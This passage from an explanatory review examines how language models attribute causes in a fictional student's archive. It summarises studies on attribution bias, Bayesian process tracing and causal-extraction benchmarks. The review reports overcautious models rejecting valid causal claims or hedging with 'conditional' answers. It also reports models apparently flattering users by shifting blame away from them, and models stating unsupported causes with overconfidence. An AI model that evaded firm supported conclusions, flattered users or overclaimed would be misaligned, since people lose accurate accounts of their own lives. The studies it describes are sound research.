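d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

If a model gives 40% to effort, 20% to ability, 30% to difficulty and 10% to luck, d is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. A positive score means that the model gives more weight to causes in the person than to causes outside them, which reflects well on the person after a success and badly after a failure. But the score combines effort with ability, and Weiner's theory predicts very different consequences for each. Two models could have the same d for Maya's failed experiment even if one attributed it mainly to low effort, which could encourage her to try harder, and the other to low ability, which could lead her to give up.

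The researchers tested three open models. Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest, mostly attributed both success and failure to difficulty and luck. Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B relied most on effort, although Qwen also attributed many failures to luck. The models tended to put success down to the person and failure down to circumstances, as people do. But when the researchers compared three sizes of Llama, the largest showed the reverse, with more external explanations for success and more internal ones for failure. A checker therefore could not correct every model in the same direction.

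The results also varied by identity. The models gave more internal explanations for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups, and mostly external ones for White and Black men. They often attributed the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people to internal causes. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups receive less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are less uniform. In tests with two people, for example, the models attributed White people's failures more to internal causes, which the researchers acknowledge runs counter to real-world power dynamics.

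The statistical tests on single individuals are weaker evidence of bias than they may appear. After corrections for the number of tests, between 78% and 89% were significant, depending on the model and the type of identity. But each test checked only whether the score for one group differed from zero. A model that gave every group a score of 0.3 could produce a significant result on every test while treating the groups identically. Showing that a model treats two groups differently requires a direct comparison of their scores.

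Mentioning other people in a prompt also changed the models' explanations. When two people failed at the same task, all three models gave more internal explanations for a person's failure than when that person appeared alone. The models' choices also shifted when the prompt included an observer's explanation, and the size of the shift sometimes depended on who the observer was. Maya's archive contains many such observers. If her supervisor once wrote that the experiment failed because she was careless, that opinion could influence the model's explanation even if the supervisor had never seen her work.

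Small changes in wording mattered too. When the researchers changed "X, a British" to "X, who is British", Llama-3.3-70B chose the same explanation in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the nationality and the area of life. They reasonably treat this as stable enough for measuring averages, but a trivial rewording could sometimes change the cause the model gives for one person.

### Asking a model to take both sides

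Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested whether a model's explanation of a failure depends on its assigned role. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks in which either the AI agent or something outside it could plausibly be at fault. In half of them, an agent worked for a human, and in the other half, one agent carried out another's plan. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had done the work and once as an outside reviewer, and had to choose an internal or external cause each time.

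The table shows how often the choice changed with the role. In the classic pattern, the model blames outside factors when in the agent's role and blames the agent when in the reviewer's role. The reverse pattern is the opposite. There were 100 records of each type, so the figures are also percentages.

| Model | Working for a human: classic | Working for a human: reverse | Working with an agent: classic | Working with an agent: reverse |
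|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

The classic pattern was far more common than the other for every model. Inconsistency alone would have made the two about equally common, so the role shifted the models' judgements in a particular direction. Li and colleagues call the actor–observer difference well established in people and cite Malle's meta-analysis, which found almost no difference overall. The meta-analysis did find one for failures, which are all that Li and colleagues tested, so their comparison is still reasonable.

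They also suggest that more capable models are less affected, citing GPT-5.1's score of 5 when the agent worked for a human. But GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of those 100 records, so few judgements could change. When it judged work between two agents, it showed the classic pattern as often as GPT-5-mini. A model's judgements can be consistent across roles because it assesses the evidence well or because it nearly always blames the same party.

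The tendency to blame the agent over the human user could affect personal explanations. Li and colleagues don't explain the tendency, but it may arise because training on users' approval teaches models to flatter them. An assistant that avoids blaming its user might favour the overload formulation when Maya asks about her resignation, and the disengagement formulation when her supervisor asks about it.

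In a second experiment, the correct cause was known. Models had to judge whether an answer to a question was right and, if not, whether essential evidence was missing or the reasoning was faulty. Three models that judged each case in both roles were right 34% to 56% of the time, and taking both roles helped little or not at all in most comparisons. The researchers then trained a small model to state the view suggested by its role, test it against the evidence and reach a conclusion that didn't depend on the role. It judged 71% of cases correctly on financial questions and 61% on database questions, but its judgement still changed with the role in 12% and 22% of cases, respectively.

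A model could explain Maya's case twice, once as her defender and once as a sceptical colleague. Differences between the two explanations may show which evidence is ambiguous, but the explanations may still be wrong where they agree.

### Causes, responsibility and blame

Explaining an event is different from judging the people involved. Maya may have resigned because her supervisor left, but the supervisor might have had no way of foreseeing this. Even a supervisor who did foresee it might deserve no blame, for example if they had to move to care for a sick child. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge responsibility and blame. They wrote some scenarios based on psychological research and adapted others from Reddit posts in which users ask whether they were in the wrong.

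In one scenario, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to attack. The general doesn't know that workers are inside one of them, but the platoon leader does and chooses that building. Models rate each person's responsibility and blame, from none to high. The researchers kept only questions on which two human experts gave the same answer, which left 7,639. The best of 32 models, Grok-4.3, matched the experts on 58% of these. Most models matched them less often on blame than on responsibility, perhaps because blame also depends on excuses and moral severity.

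Yu and colleagues then examined the internal activity of five smaller models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They found patterns that corresponded to factors such as whether a person acted intentionally, had a duty to prevent the harm, or could have prevented it (controllability). Strengthening or weakening the patterns for intention and duty moved the models' judgements in the direction that human attribution theory predicts. Changing the pattern for controllability had the least consistent effect. Larger models may handle controllability better, but a model that gives it too little weight could blame Maya for exhaustion that she had no practical way to avoid.

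When Maya asks why she left, the model should first explain what caused her to leave, because she may not be asking who was at fault. It should avoid words such as "failed" or "neglected" unless she wants a judgement and the archive supports one.

### From short tests to long archives

"Talent or Luck?" gives the model a sentence or two and no evidence about what caused the outcome, so the model can rely only on what it associates with such people and events. According to the paper, there is no correct answer, so a high score shows a lean towards internal causes but not an error. In an archive, if Maya's laboratory notes record that the freezer broke down, even a model that strongly favours effort should mention it. The biases found in short tests may therefore shrink when the evidence is clear. They are likely to matter most for causes that leave few traces, such as a gradual loss of interest.

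Long archives also create opportunities for bias that short tests lack. A model first has to decide which of thousands of entries are relevant. If it leans towards internal causes, it might select the days when Maya wrote that she was bored and leave out the days when she was travelling. Its explanation could then fit the selected entries perfectly. An archive also reveals someone's gender, religion and nationality through many small details, so removing the person's name would not hide these traits.

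The four options in "Talent or Luck?" leave out most real explanations. Raj and colleagues give the example of Mary, who did not receive an award in a mathematics competition because she never entered it. Many causes are also not clearly internal or external. Maya's lack of sleep was a condition of her own body, but worry about her father may have caused it. Labelling the lack of sleep as internal would hide that possible cause. The label also omits what would have happened if she had slept well, which a causal claim must include.

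All of these tests give the model the outcome, so they can't measure hindsight bias, which is how much knowing the outcome changes its reading of the record. Measuring that would require changing or hiding the outcome, just as testing for bias against a group would require changing a person's stated identity in an otherwise identical archive. The models in these studies are also older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may favour different causes.

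After writing the formulations, a model can label each cause as internal or external, and as stable or temporary, to help it spot bias. The labels don't establish which formulation is right. If the model prefers the disengagement formulation mainly because of the June entry, which fits both formulations, the preference may only reflect a tendency to favour internal causes.

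## Testing the rival explanations against the record

Maya, the fictional doctoral student, wrote in a June entry that she wanted to leave. The entry is compatible with both explanations of her case, but it could still favour one if she was more likely to write it under that explanation. Political scientists look for this kind of difference when they study single events, a method they call process tracing. Tannenwald, for example, asked why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the crises after the Second World War. Deterrence, a lack of military usefulness and a taboo could each explain this, and Tannenwald searched official documents and memoirs for evidence of the taboo.

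### Four tests and their likelihood ratios

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests that an explanation can pass or fail:

- *Straw in the wind*: passing or failing shifts the balance only slightly.
- *Hoop*: failing eliminates the explanation, but passing does not confirm it.
- *Smoking gun*: passing confirms the explanation, but failing only weakens it somewhat.
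- *Doubly decisive*: passing confirms the explanation and eliminates its rivals, and failing eliminates it.

Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly. Fairfield and Charman (2017) argue in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* that we don't need them, because evidence favours one explanation over another to varying degrees. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true by its probability if a rival is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help us choose between them.

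The table restates the tests this way, using invented probabilities. The explanation being tested is that an unsolicited job offer led Maya to resign, and the rival is that exhaustion did.

| Test | Evidence | Probability if the offer was the cause | Probability if exhaustion was | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | She edited her CV in February | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
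| Hoop | She remembers some contact with another employer before resigning | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.08 |
| Smoking gun | She told a friend that month that she would have stayed without the offer | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | An employer's records show that she accepted an unsolicited offer days before resigning | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 | 0.05 |

If Maya remembers no contact with another employer, the odds of the job offer explanation fall to about a twelfth of what they were. The odds fall only slightly if she never told a friend that the offer changed her mind, because most people wouldn't have said so even if it had.

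Names like "smoking gun" can make evidence sound stronger than it is. Fairfield and Charman discuss a published illustration of a smoking gun with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, a ratio of only 4. They prefer to measure evidence in decibels, the logarithmic scale used for sound, on which a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 100 is 20. They suggest about 30 decibels, or a ratio of 1,000, for decisive evidence. Even the last row of the table, at 17 decibels, falls short of that.

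A likelihood ratio also needs a specific rival explanation. In an example from Fairfield and Charman, the police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. If the only other suspect is a stranger to A, the glove is strong evidence against A. If the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it, the evidence is much weaker. We can't say clearly how likely the glove would be "if A is innocent" until we know who else might have committed the murder.

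### Maya's case in numbers

Suppose a model considers four candidates for the main cause of Maya's resignation: her supervisor's departure, exhaustion that began before June, an outside job offer, and something that left no record. A candidate is the main cause if she would have finished her doctorate without it, but would still have left if any one of the others had been absent. This definition allows only one main cause and leaves out her father's illness for now.

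Each candidate starts with a prior, which is its probability before the model considers the evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the updated probability of each explanation H after evidence E:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ)

The model multiplies each explanation's prior by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then divides by the sum of the four products. The table uses two pieces of evidence, the June diary entries and the absence of recruiter emails, and all the inputs are invented.

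| Main cause | Prior | June entries | No recruiter emails | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's departure | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.0315 | 14.4% |
| Earlier exhaustion | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1350 | 61.6% |
| Outside offer | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.0120 | 5.5% |
| Something unrecorded | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.0405 | 18.5% |

The supervisor announced the departure in November, so it can't explain what Maya wrote in June. If it was the main cause, the June entries must have come from an ordinary low point, and the model gives this a probability of 0.10. An exhausted student would be much more likely to write them. The diary alone raises the probability of exhaustion from 30% to 52%. The missing emails then raise it to 62%, but only by making the job offer less likely. They don't distinguish exhaustion from the supervisor's departure, because the emails are equally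 likely to be missing in either case.

The 61.6% is the probability that exhaustion was the main cause, given these inputs, and not its share of her decision.

### How fragile the result is

Surveys can't supply the priors, because even good population rates only set bounds on how likely it is that a given cause produced one person's outcome. Fairfield and Charman suggest starting with equal priors, trying several sets, or reporting only the likelihood ratios so that readers can use their own priors. The likelihoods are also partly guesses. The table varies some of the inputs and holds the rest fixed.

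| Change | Departure | Exhaustion | Offer | Unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 61.6% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| All four priors are 0.25 | 10.3% | 51.7% | 6.9% | 31.0% |
| Recruiters usually telephone, so no emails has a probability of 0.8 under the offer | 12.4% | 52.9% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| June entries have a probability of 0.30 under departure | 33.5% | 47.9% | 4.3% | 14.4% |
| June entries have a probability of 0.30 under every explanation | 41.4% | 35.5% | 5.3% | 17.8% |

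Exhaustion stays ahead of the supervisor's departure unless the prior for departure is more than five times as large. This ranking is much more sensitive to how the diary is read. If students who later finish often write that they want to leave, 0.10 is too low. If exhausted students often keep such thoughts out of their diaries, 0.50 is too high. If both figures are 0.30, the diary no longer matters and the supervisor's departure becomes the leading explanation.

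Another problem with "something unrecorded" is that it is almost as vague as "A is innocent", so nobody can say with much confidence how likely the June entries would be if it were true. Raising that likelihood from 0.30 to 0.60 would increase the updated probability of "something unrecorded" from 18.5% to 31.2%. It is still worth including, because leaving it out would mean assuming that the archive contains the real cause.

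The model also has to add the father's illness to its list of explanations. Fairfield and Charman advise starting again with new priors whenever a new explanation appears. The illness also came after June, so the model can give it the same likelihoods as the supervisor's departure. If the illness gets a prior of 0.20 and the other priors shrink in proportion, the probability of exhaustion falls to 55.9%, and the probability of the illness is 9.3%.

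Maya said a year later that she left because her father was ill, and the fact that she said so is also evidence. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating all testimony this way, by asking how likely the person would be to make the statement under each explanation. If illness is an easier reason to give, the probability that Maya would give it might be 0.8 if it was true and 0.5 if she actually left because of exhaustion. Her remark would then favor illness over exhaustion by a likelihood ratio of only 1.6.

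Fairfield and Charman accept that the numbers in these calculations are somewhat arbitrary, but say they are mainly useful for training intuition and showing exactly where people disagree. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, quotes the political scientist Macartan Humphreys's view that the calculation reveals the judgements researchers were already making. In Maya's case, it shows that the result depends mostly on how often students who go on to finish write entries like hers, which is more useful for the model to tell her than "61.6%".

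### Ten entries with one complaint

Suppose Maya wrote ten diary entries over the summer, each with a likelihood of 0.50 under exhaustion and 0.10 under the supervisor's departure. A model that counted them as ten separate pieces of evidence would multiply by five ten times and get a ratio of almost 10 million in favor of exhaustion.

This is wrong because the entries are not independent. The correct rule for two pieces of evidence is

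P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H)

The last term is the probability of the second entry when we know about the first. Someone who has written once that she wants to leave will probably write it again, whatever later makes her resign. If each repetition has a probability of 0.9 under exhaustion and 0.8 under the supervisor's departure, it multiplies the ratio by only 1.125. Nine repetitions multiply it by about 2.9, so the ten entries have a combined ratio of about 14.

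Repetition can still be informative. Ten entries in one bad week add little, but an entry written after a restful holiday is harder to explain as a passing low point.

Different sources can depend on each other too. Fairfield and Charman imagine an informant who tells a researcher the same story that a newspaper printed seven months earlier. The informant may have read the article, so finding it after the interview is less surprising and adds less evidence than an independent report would. If Maya's friend emails that she "seemed burnt out all summer", the model should check whether the friend saw this or heard it from Maya. When this is unclear, it is safer to treat similar statements from similar sources as one piece of evidence.

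### When causes combine

The worked example assumes a single main cause. Maya may instead have left because she was already exhausted when she lost her supervisor, though neither would have been enough alone. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, recommend writing a combination like this as a separate explanation that excludes the others. Their example is a rebellion that might arise from greed, from grievance, or from greedy leaders exploiting aggrieved followers. The last explanation differs from the first two because it implies that rebellion is unlikely if either greed or grievance is missing.

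For Maya, the model could divide the prior of 0.30 for exhaustion equally between "exhaustion alone" and "exhaustion and departure together". Both imply that she was already exhausted in June, so they have the same likelihoods and each ends at 30.8%. The probability that the supervisor's departure was a necessary part of the story then rises from 14.4% to 45.2% (14.4% + 30.8%), although the evidence hasn't changed. A low probability for a cause acting alone therefore doesn't show that the cause made no difference.

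To decide between the two explanations, the model needs evidence from after November. If Maya looked for a new supervisor and resigned only when she couldn't find one, the combined explanation becomes more likely. If she ignored a colleague's offer to supervise her, exhaustion alone becomes more likely.

Bennett and colleagues object to explanations of the form "this matters too". As with a vague list of contributing factors, we can't work out from such a claim what evidence to expect. They also advise trying simple explanations first and adding combinations only if the evidence suggests they would help.

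Researchers have disagreed about whether compatible explanations need special rules. In a 2019 note to the earlier article, Collier praised Zaks's work on explanations that can be true together. Bennett and colleagues reply that one of Zaks's formulas leads to a contradiction. The formula multiplies the chances that a clue is missing under each of two explanations to get the chance that it is missing if both are true. But if "she left because of exhaustion from the failed experiment" is true, then "she left because of exhaustion" is already true. Adding the second statement to the first gives no new information, yet the formula would lower the chance that the clue is missing. The model can use ordinary probability without this formula if it writes explanations that can't be true together.

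### Timing, and whether the effect stops and returns

The model's likelihoods are mostly guesses, but it can improve on them by looking for evidence of how the supposed cause and effect changed together. The simplest check is timing, starting from the date Maya learned of the departure, which may be earlier than the official email. If she heard rumours in May, the departure could explain the June entries after all.

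One event can come before another without causing it. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024), Joshi, Saparov and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on statements that one event came before another, then asked about causes. The models often inferred that the earlier event had caused the later one, and the larger models did so more often. Further training corrected the error, and these models are now old, but an archive sorted by date could still lead a model to make the same mistake.

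Evidence for a cause is stronger when the effect stops after the cause is removed and returns after the cause does. Doctors use this check when they suspect that a drug has harmed a patient. The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, assigns points to the result. LiverTox, a US government reference on drug-related liver injury, lists the scale's ten questions. The table adapts five of them to the claim that Maya slept less because she was caring for her father. It supposes that an aunt took over his care for a few weeks.

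| Question about a drug | Yes | No | Question about Maya's sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction appear after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Did the short nights begin after her father fell ill? |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug? | +1 | 0 | Did she sleep longer while her aunt was there? |
| Did it return when the patient restarted the drug? | +2 | −1 | Did the short nights return when her aunt left? |
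| Could something else have caused it alone? | −1 | +2 | Could deadlines explain the short nights? |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 | 0 | Were her nights shorter in weeks when she travelled more? |

The other five questions cover earlier reports of the reaction, the patient's own past reactions, a placebo, toxic levels of the drug in the body, and objective confirmation. An answer of "don't know" scores 0. A total of 9 or more means the drug is a definite cause of the reaction, 5 to 8 a probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible cause, and 0 or less a doubtful cause.

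A model should use the scale's questions but not its point scores. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, note that nobody has justified the scale's weights or cut-offs. When seven of them used it to judge 40 suspected reactions in children, their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.45), and kappa was 0.44 on 40 more cases. In another study, summarised by LiverTox, two reviewers agreed in only 45% of 225 suspected liver injuries. Gallagher and colleagues also found that "unknown" answers lowered the scores of reactions they all considered definite. Scores would fall in the same way if a person's archive lacked answers to most of the questions.

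Even an effect that returns with its suspected cause can mislead. In *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a 2026 case report, a patient became less depressed after stopping a diabetes drug, and the depression came back after a restart. The case scored 7, or "probable", for the drug as the cause. But the drug's level takes about a week to fall by half, so roughly a quarter remained after the two-week break, and the relapse may not have come from the restart alone. Tiredness can linger too, so if Maya slept badly in the first days of her aunt's visit, that would be only weak evidence against the claim.

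Maya resigned once, so the model can apply this check only to conditions that came and went beforehand, such as her sleep, her missed meetings and her wish to leave.

### Other times in the same life

Earlier episodes can show how Maya responded to a similar cause. Fairfield and Charman likewise draw on earlier attempts at reform to help explain Chile's 2005 tax reform. Suppose Maya's supervisor spent a term abroad during Maya's second year, and Maya worked steadily throughout. If her steady work has a probability of 0.2 under the departure explanation and 0.6 under exhaustion, it favours exhaustion by a ratio of 3. The ratio is only 3 because she knew her supervisor would come back.

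The model should choose the comparison before it sees how each episode ended. It might list every term in which Maya was exhausted, including those when she was content to stay, and then check how often she wrote about leaving. The list should draw on her calendar and sleep tracker as well as her diary.

### Experiments on one person

When a possible cause is still present, the user can vary it on purpose. Doctors do something similar in an N-of-1 trial, a randomised trial with a single patient, who alternates between treatments or between a treatment and a placebo. According to *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials*, Guyatt and colleagues first described one in clinical medicine in 1986, in a patient with severe asthma. *Application of n-of-1 treatment trials in schizophrenia* compares these trials to ordinary trial and error with added protection against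 bias, such as a balanced order of treatments, systematic measurement and, where possible, keeping the patient from knowing which treatment is in use.

Suppose Maya still sleeps badly and suspects her afternoon coffee. She could plan six pairs of four-day blocks, with ordinary coffee in one block of each pair and decaffeinated in the other. A flatmate tosses a coin to decide the order within each pair and makes the coffee without telling her which it is. She ignores the first night of each block, so the previous block's effects can wear off, and compares her average sleep on the remaining nights. If the caffeine made no difference, the chance that she would sleep longer on decaffeinated coffee in all six pairs would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

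An N-of-1 trial needs a stable, lasting problem and a cause whose effects come and go quickly. *N of 1 trials and the optimal individualisation of drug treatments* sets out these conditions for medicines, and *N-of-1 trials*, a 2023 review, rules out illnesses that pass on their own or rarely show symptoms. Most life events meet none of these conditions. Nobody can make Maya's father ill in randomly chosen months, and she can't return to the same doctorate each time she leaves it.

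A clear result about coffee would also apply only to her sleep now. It wouldn't show why she slept badly in January of her third year, when she had other worries and may have drunk less coffee. These experiments are therefore better at finding what keeps a problem going than what started it. They are also rare in clinical practice, and the scoping review suggests that one reason may be the lack of evidence that they improve patients' outcomes.

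### How well models find causes in text

A model can apply these methods only if it can work out from the archive what may have caused what. Models do this well in short passages. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 passages, which average 229 tokens: one about a cause in the text, one about the effect of a new action, and one about what would have happened if something had been different. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%.

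| Model | Cause in the text | Effect of a new action | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 82% | 73% |

Models did worst on the counterfactual questions, which are closest to what Maya is asking. Their mistakes about causes in the text came mostly from details that were true but irrelevant, and an archive has many of those. On the harder questions, models more often departed from the passage.

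Longer texts with many causes are much harder. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) removed the causal diagrams from 292 academic papers, each about 40,000 characters long, and asked models to reconstruct them. They told the models how many factors to include. The diagrams had 37 causal links on average. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an F1 score of 0.535, where 1 would mean that it found everything and added nothing wrong. It scored 0.85 for the validity of the links it drew, but only 0.31 for recovering the links in the original diagrams.

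Scores were around half as high for papers that mentioned the fewest of the factors in their diagrams as for those that mentioned most of them. Supplying the names of all the factors hardly helped. Under a slightly different scoring method, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.551. Finding the factors was therefore not the main difficulty.

The test is probably somewhat harsher than it looks, because about 12% of the factors didn't appear in the text at all and two experts could reasonably draw different diagrams from one paper. The models' links usually had some support in the text and almost never pointed the wrong way, but most were not the ones the authors considered important. An explanation of Maya's resignation could likewise cite real entries for every link and still miss the main cause. The models in the therapy studies instead drew too many links, so the kind of error may depend on the task.

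Results on stories are older but consistent with this. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024), found that models did better when a story told events in causal order. The models also relied on what usually causes what, even when the story differed, and became less accurate as stories grew longer. Having the model write out the causal graph first made its answers more reliable. Li, Pan and Pi (2025), in *Beyond LLMs*, added a step in which the model checks whether the later event in each link would have happened without the earlier one, and removes the link if so. Their method produced better causal graphs of 100 chapters and short stories than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did, but it also used a separately trained classifier, so the added step may not explain the improvement.

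Models also need to recognise when a diarist denies a cause. *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (Hagen, Allein and Potthast, 2026) collects 198,641 causal claims and denials from the titles of Reddit posts about science. It notes that models trained without examples of denials tend to misread them as causal claims. Such a model might record "I'm not leaving because of Dad" as evidence that Maya left because of her father.

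Some models have the opposite problem and resist causal conclusions. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested models on 454 short cases written by experts. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims at the simplest level. On counterfactual questions, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional", meaning that the answer depends on missing information, 92% of the time. It correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while the older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%. "Conditional" is often the right answer about a life, but not when the record rules an explanation out. Chang reduced the problem by having a second model check whether each answer followed from the first model's reasoning and send it back if it didn't. The checker wasn't given the correct answers, so the improvement suggests that GPT-5.2's reasoning had often supported a firmer conclusion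 than the one it gave.

These models all predate the best ones of late 2026, which may score higher. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a review of the field, found that most tests still use news, Wikipedia or general knowledge rather than practical material such as clinical records. It also reports that accuracy drops sharply when an event in a long text has several causes of different strengths, as Maya's resignation may have had.

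## How often models name causes the record does not support

Maya, the fictional doctoral student, slept for less than six hours on most nights in January. A model with only her tracker's data might be right to tell her that stress was keeping her awake, but the data would not support the claim. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of epistemic overreach by asking three models to explain unusual days in students' lives.

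### The test on students' sensor data

The data came from three earlier studies that tracked American college students through phones and other devices. A day counted as unusual if a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's own recent average.

| Dataset | Students | Length of study | Unusual days |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 45 | One ten-week term | 229 |
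| GLOBEM | 237 | Several years | 300 |
| CollegeExperience | 150 | Several years | 300 |

For each unusual day, the model saw the student's usual levels and the data for that day and the two days before it. The researchers varied how much data it received:

- *Core*: activity, sleep and mood, where available.
- *Interaction*: the core data plus signals such as phone use, calls and nearby conversation.
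- *Context*: all of the above, plus the student's own classes and deadlines in StudentLife, or location and the university's calendar in the other two datasets.

They also used two prompts. The open prompt asked what may have contributed to the unusual day, but reminded models to separate observations from interpretations and to flag weak evidence. The bounded prompt turned these reminders into strict rules. Models had to use only the evidence listed, acknowledge missing data, write cautiously when the evidence was weak, and avoid naming any cause they could not trace to the data.

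The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano. Each explained all 829 days six times, once for each combination of prompt and level of detail, which produced 14,922 explanations.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. Each question covers one form of overreach, and they fall into five groups. In the invented examples below, a model has only Maya's tracker data for January.

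| Kind of overreach | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 3 | "Worry about your father kept you awake." |
| Missing context | 3 | "Nothing else was going on that week." |
| Confidence | 3 | "You clearly don't sleep well under pressure." |
| Timing | 4 | "Your resignation in March disrupted your sleep in January." |
| Diagnosis | 3 | "You were burnt out." |

An explanation's score is the number of yes answers divided by 16, so four yes answers give a score of 0.25. People can also use the same questions to check a single explanation.

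### What the models got wrong

The table shows the average scores, along with the average for the three causal questions alone.

| Dataset | Open prompt | Bounded prompt | Causal questions only, open prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 0.168 | 0.098 | 0.394 |
| GLOBEM | 0.139 | 0.083 | 0.295 |
| CollegeExperience | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.325 |

An average of 0.168 means Claude answered yes to about 2.7 of the 16 questions per explanation. It doesn't mean that 16.8% of explanations overreached, because the yes answers could be spread evenly across the explanations or concentrated in a few.

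The causal column gives a minimum for how often models made unsupported causal claims. An explanation can score at most 1 on the three causal questions, so an average of 0.394 means at least 39% of the StudentLife explanations failed at least one of them. The minimums for GLOBEM and CollegeExperience are 29% and 32%. The real shares are probably higher, since many explanations will have failed only one or two of the questions.

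Unsupported causes were the largest component of the overall score in every dataset. Overconfidence came next, at 0.23 to 0.26, followed by unsupported diagnoses and psychological states, at 0.17 to 0.22. Models rarely mishandled missing data and almost never got the timing wrong. The four timing questions therefore lower the overall score. Without them, the StudentLife average under the open prompt would be about 0.22.

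Typically, a model described the day correctly and then added an unsupported cause, such as stress, fatigue, a disrupted routine or social withdrawal. A reader who checked the sleep figures and dates would find them accurate and might then trust the cause too.

The bounded prompt helped some models much more than others. It cut GPT-5-nano's score by about 60% in every dataset (from 0.214 to 0.080 in StudentLife). Llama's score fell by 23% to 46%, and Qwen's fell by only 6% to 18%.

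One of its rules, that models should not assert that one thing caused another unless both appeared in the data, may also have been too weak. Maya's tracker might show a late walk and a short night on the same date even if the walk didn't affect her sleep. Treating that coincidence as a cause was overreach under Claude's questions, so a model could follow the rule and still get a worse score. A stronger rule would require the model to compare nights after late walks with other nights before suggesting a link.

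### Why cautious wording is not enough

In one StudentLife case, a student was barely active and slept for almost 14 hours. Under the bounded prompt, Llama wrote that it could not determine the reason conclusively, but suggested possible reasons. Claude answered yes to 5 of the 16 questions, including those about unsupported causes and inferred health conditions.

Zhu and colleagues argue that phrases such as "may suggest stress" still claim too much if the data contain no evidence of stress. If a model mentions stress and not a cold or a broken tracker, most readers will assume that the data contained some sign of stress. Stress may contribute to almost anyone's bad day, so it does fit the prompt, which asked what "may have contributed". But if the data would look the same with or without stress, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the suggestion comes entirely from the model's general knowledge.

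A model can still offer such possibilities if it makes clear where they come from. It could tell Maya that worry, illness and late work are common reasons for short nights, and that her tracker data don't favour any of them. In another case, GPT-5-nano reported a student's low activity and long sleep, compared them with the previous days and named no cause. Claude answered no to all 16 questions.

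### Whether more data helps

On average, richer data made no difference in StudentLife and lowered the score in the other two datasets, but results varied widely between models. Each cell below gives the open-prompt scores with core, interaction and context data, in that order.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.123, 0.117, 0.123 | 0.123, 0.023, 0.016 | 0.131, 0.123, 0.016 |
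| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.175, 0.175, 0.159 | 0.177, 0.143, 0.144 | 0.169, 0.151, 0.090 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.211, 0.208, 0.223 | 0.193, 0.213, 0.215 | 0.194, 0.207, 0.200 |
| Average | 0.170, 0.167, 0.168 | 0.164, 0.126, 0.125 | 0.165, 0.160, 0.102 |

GPT-5-nano's score was slightly higher with the most data than with the least in all three datasets. Most of the improvement in GLOBEM and CollegeExperience came from Llama, whose score fell almost to zero. Llama may have become more careful, but a model this small might also have responded to a long block of data by repeating the figures. An answer that only repeats figures gets a low score because it names no causes, so a low score doesn't show that an explanation was useful.

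Zhu and colleagues suggest that StudentLife scored highest because classes and deadlines gave models material for plausible stories without showing which story was true. The table only partly supports this. StudentLife scores were already about as high with core data alone, so the deadlines neither raised nor lowered them on average.

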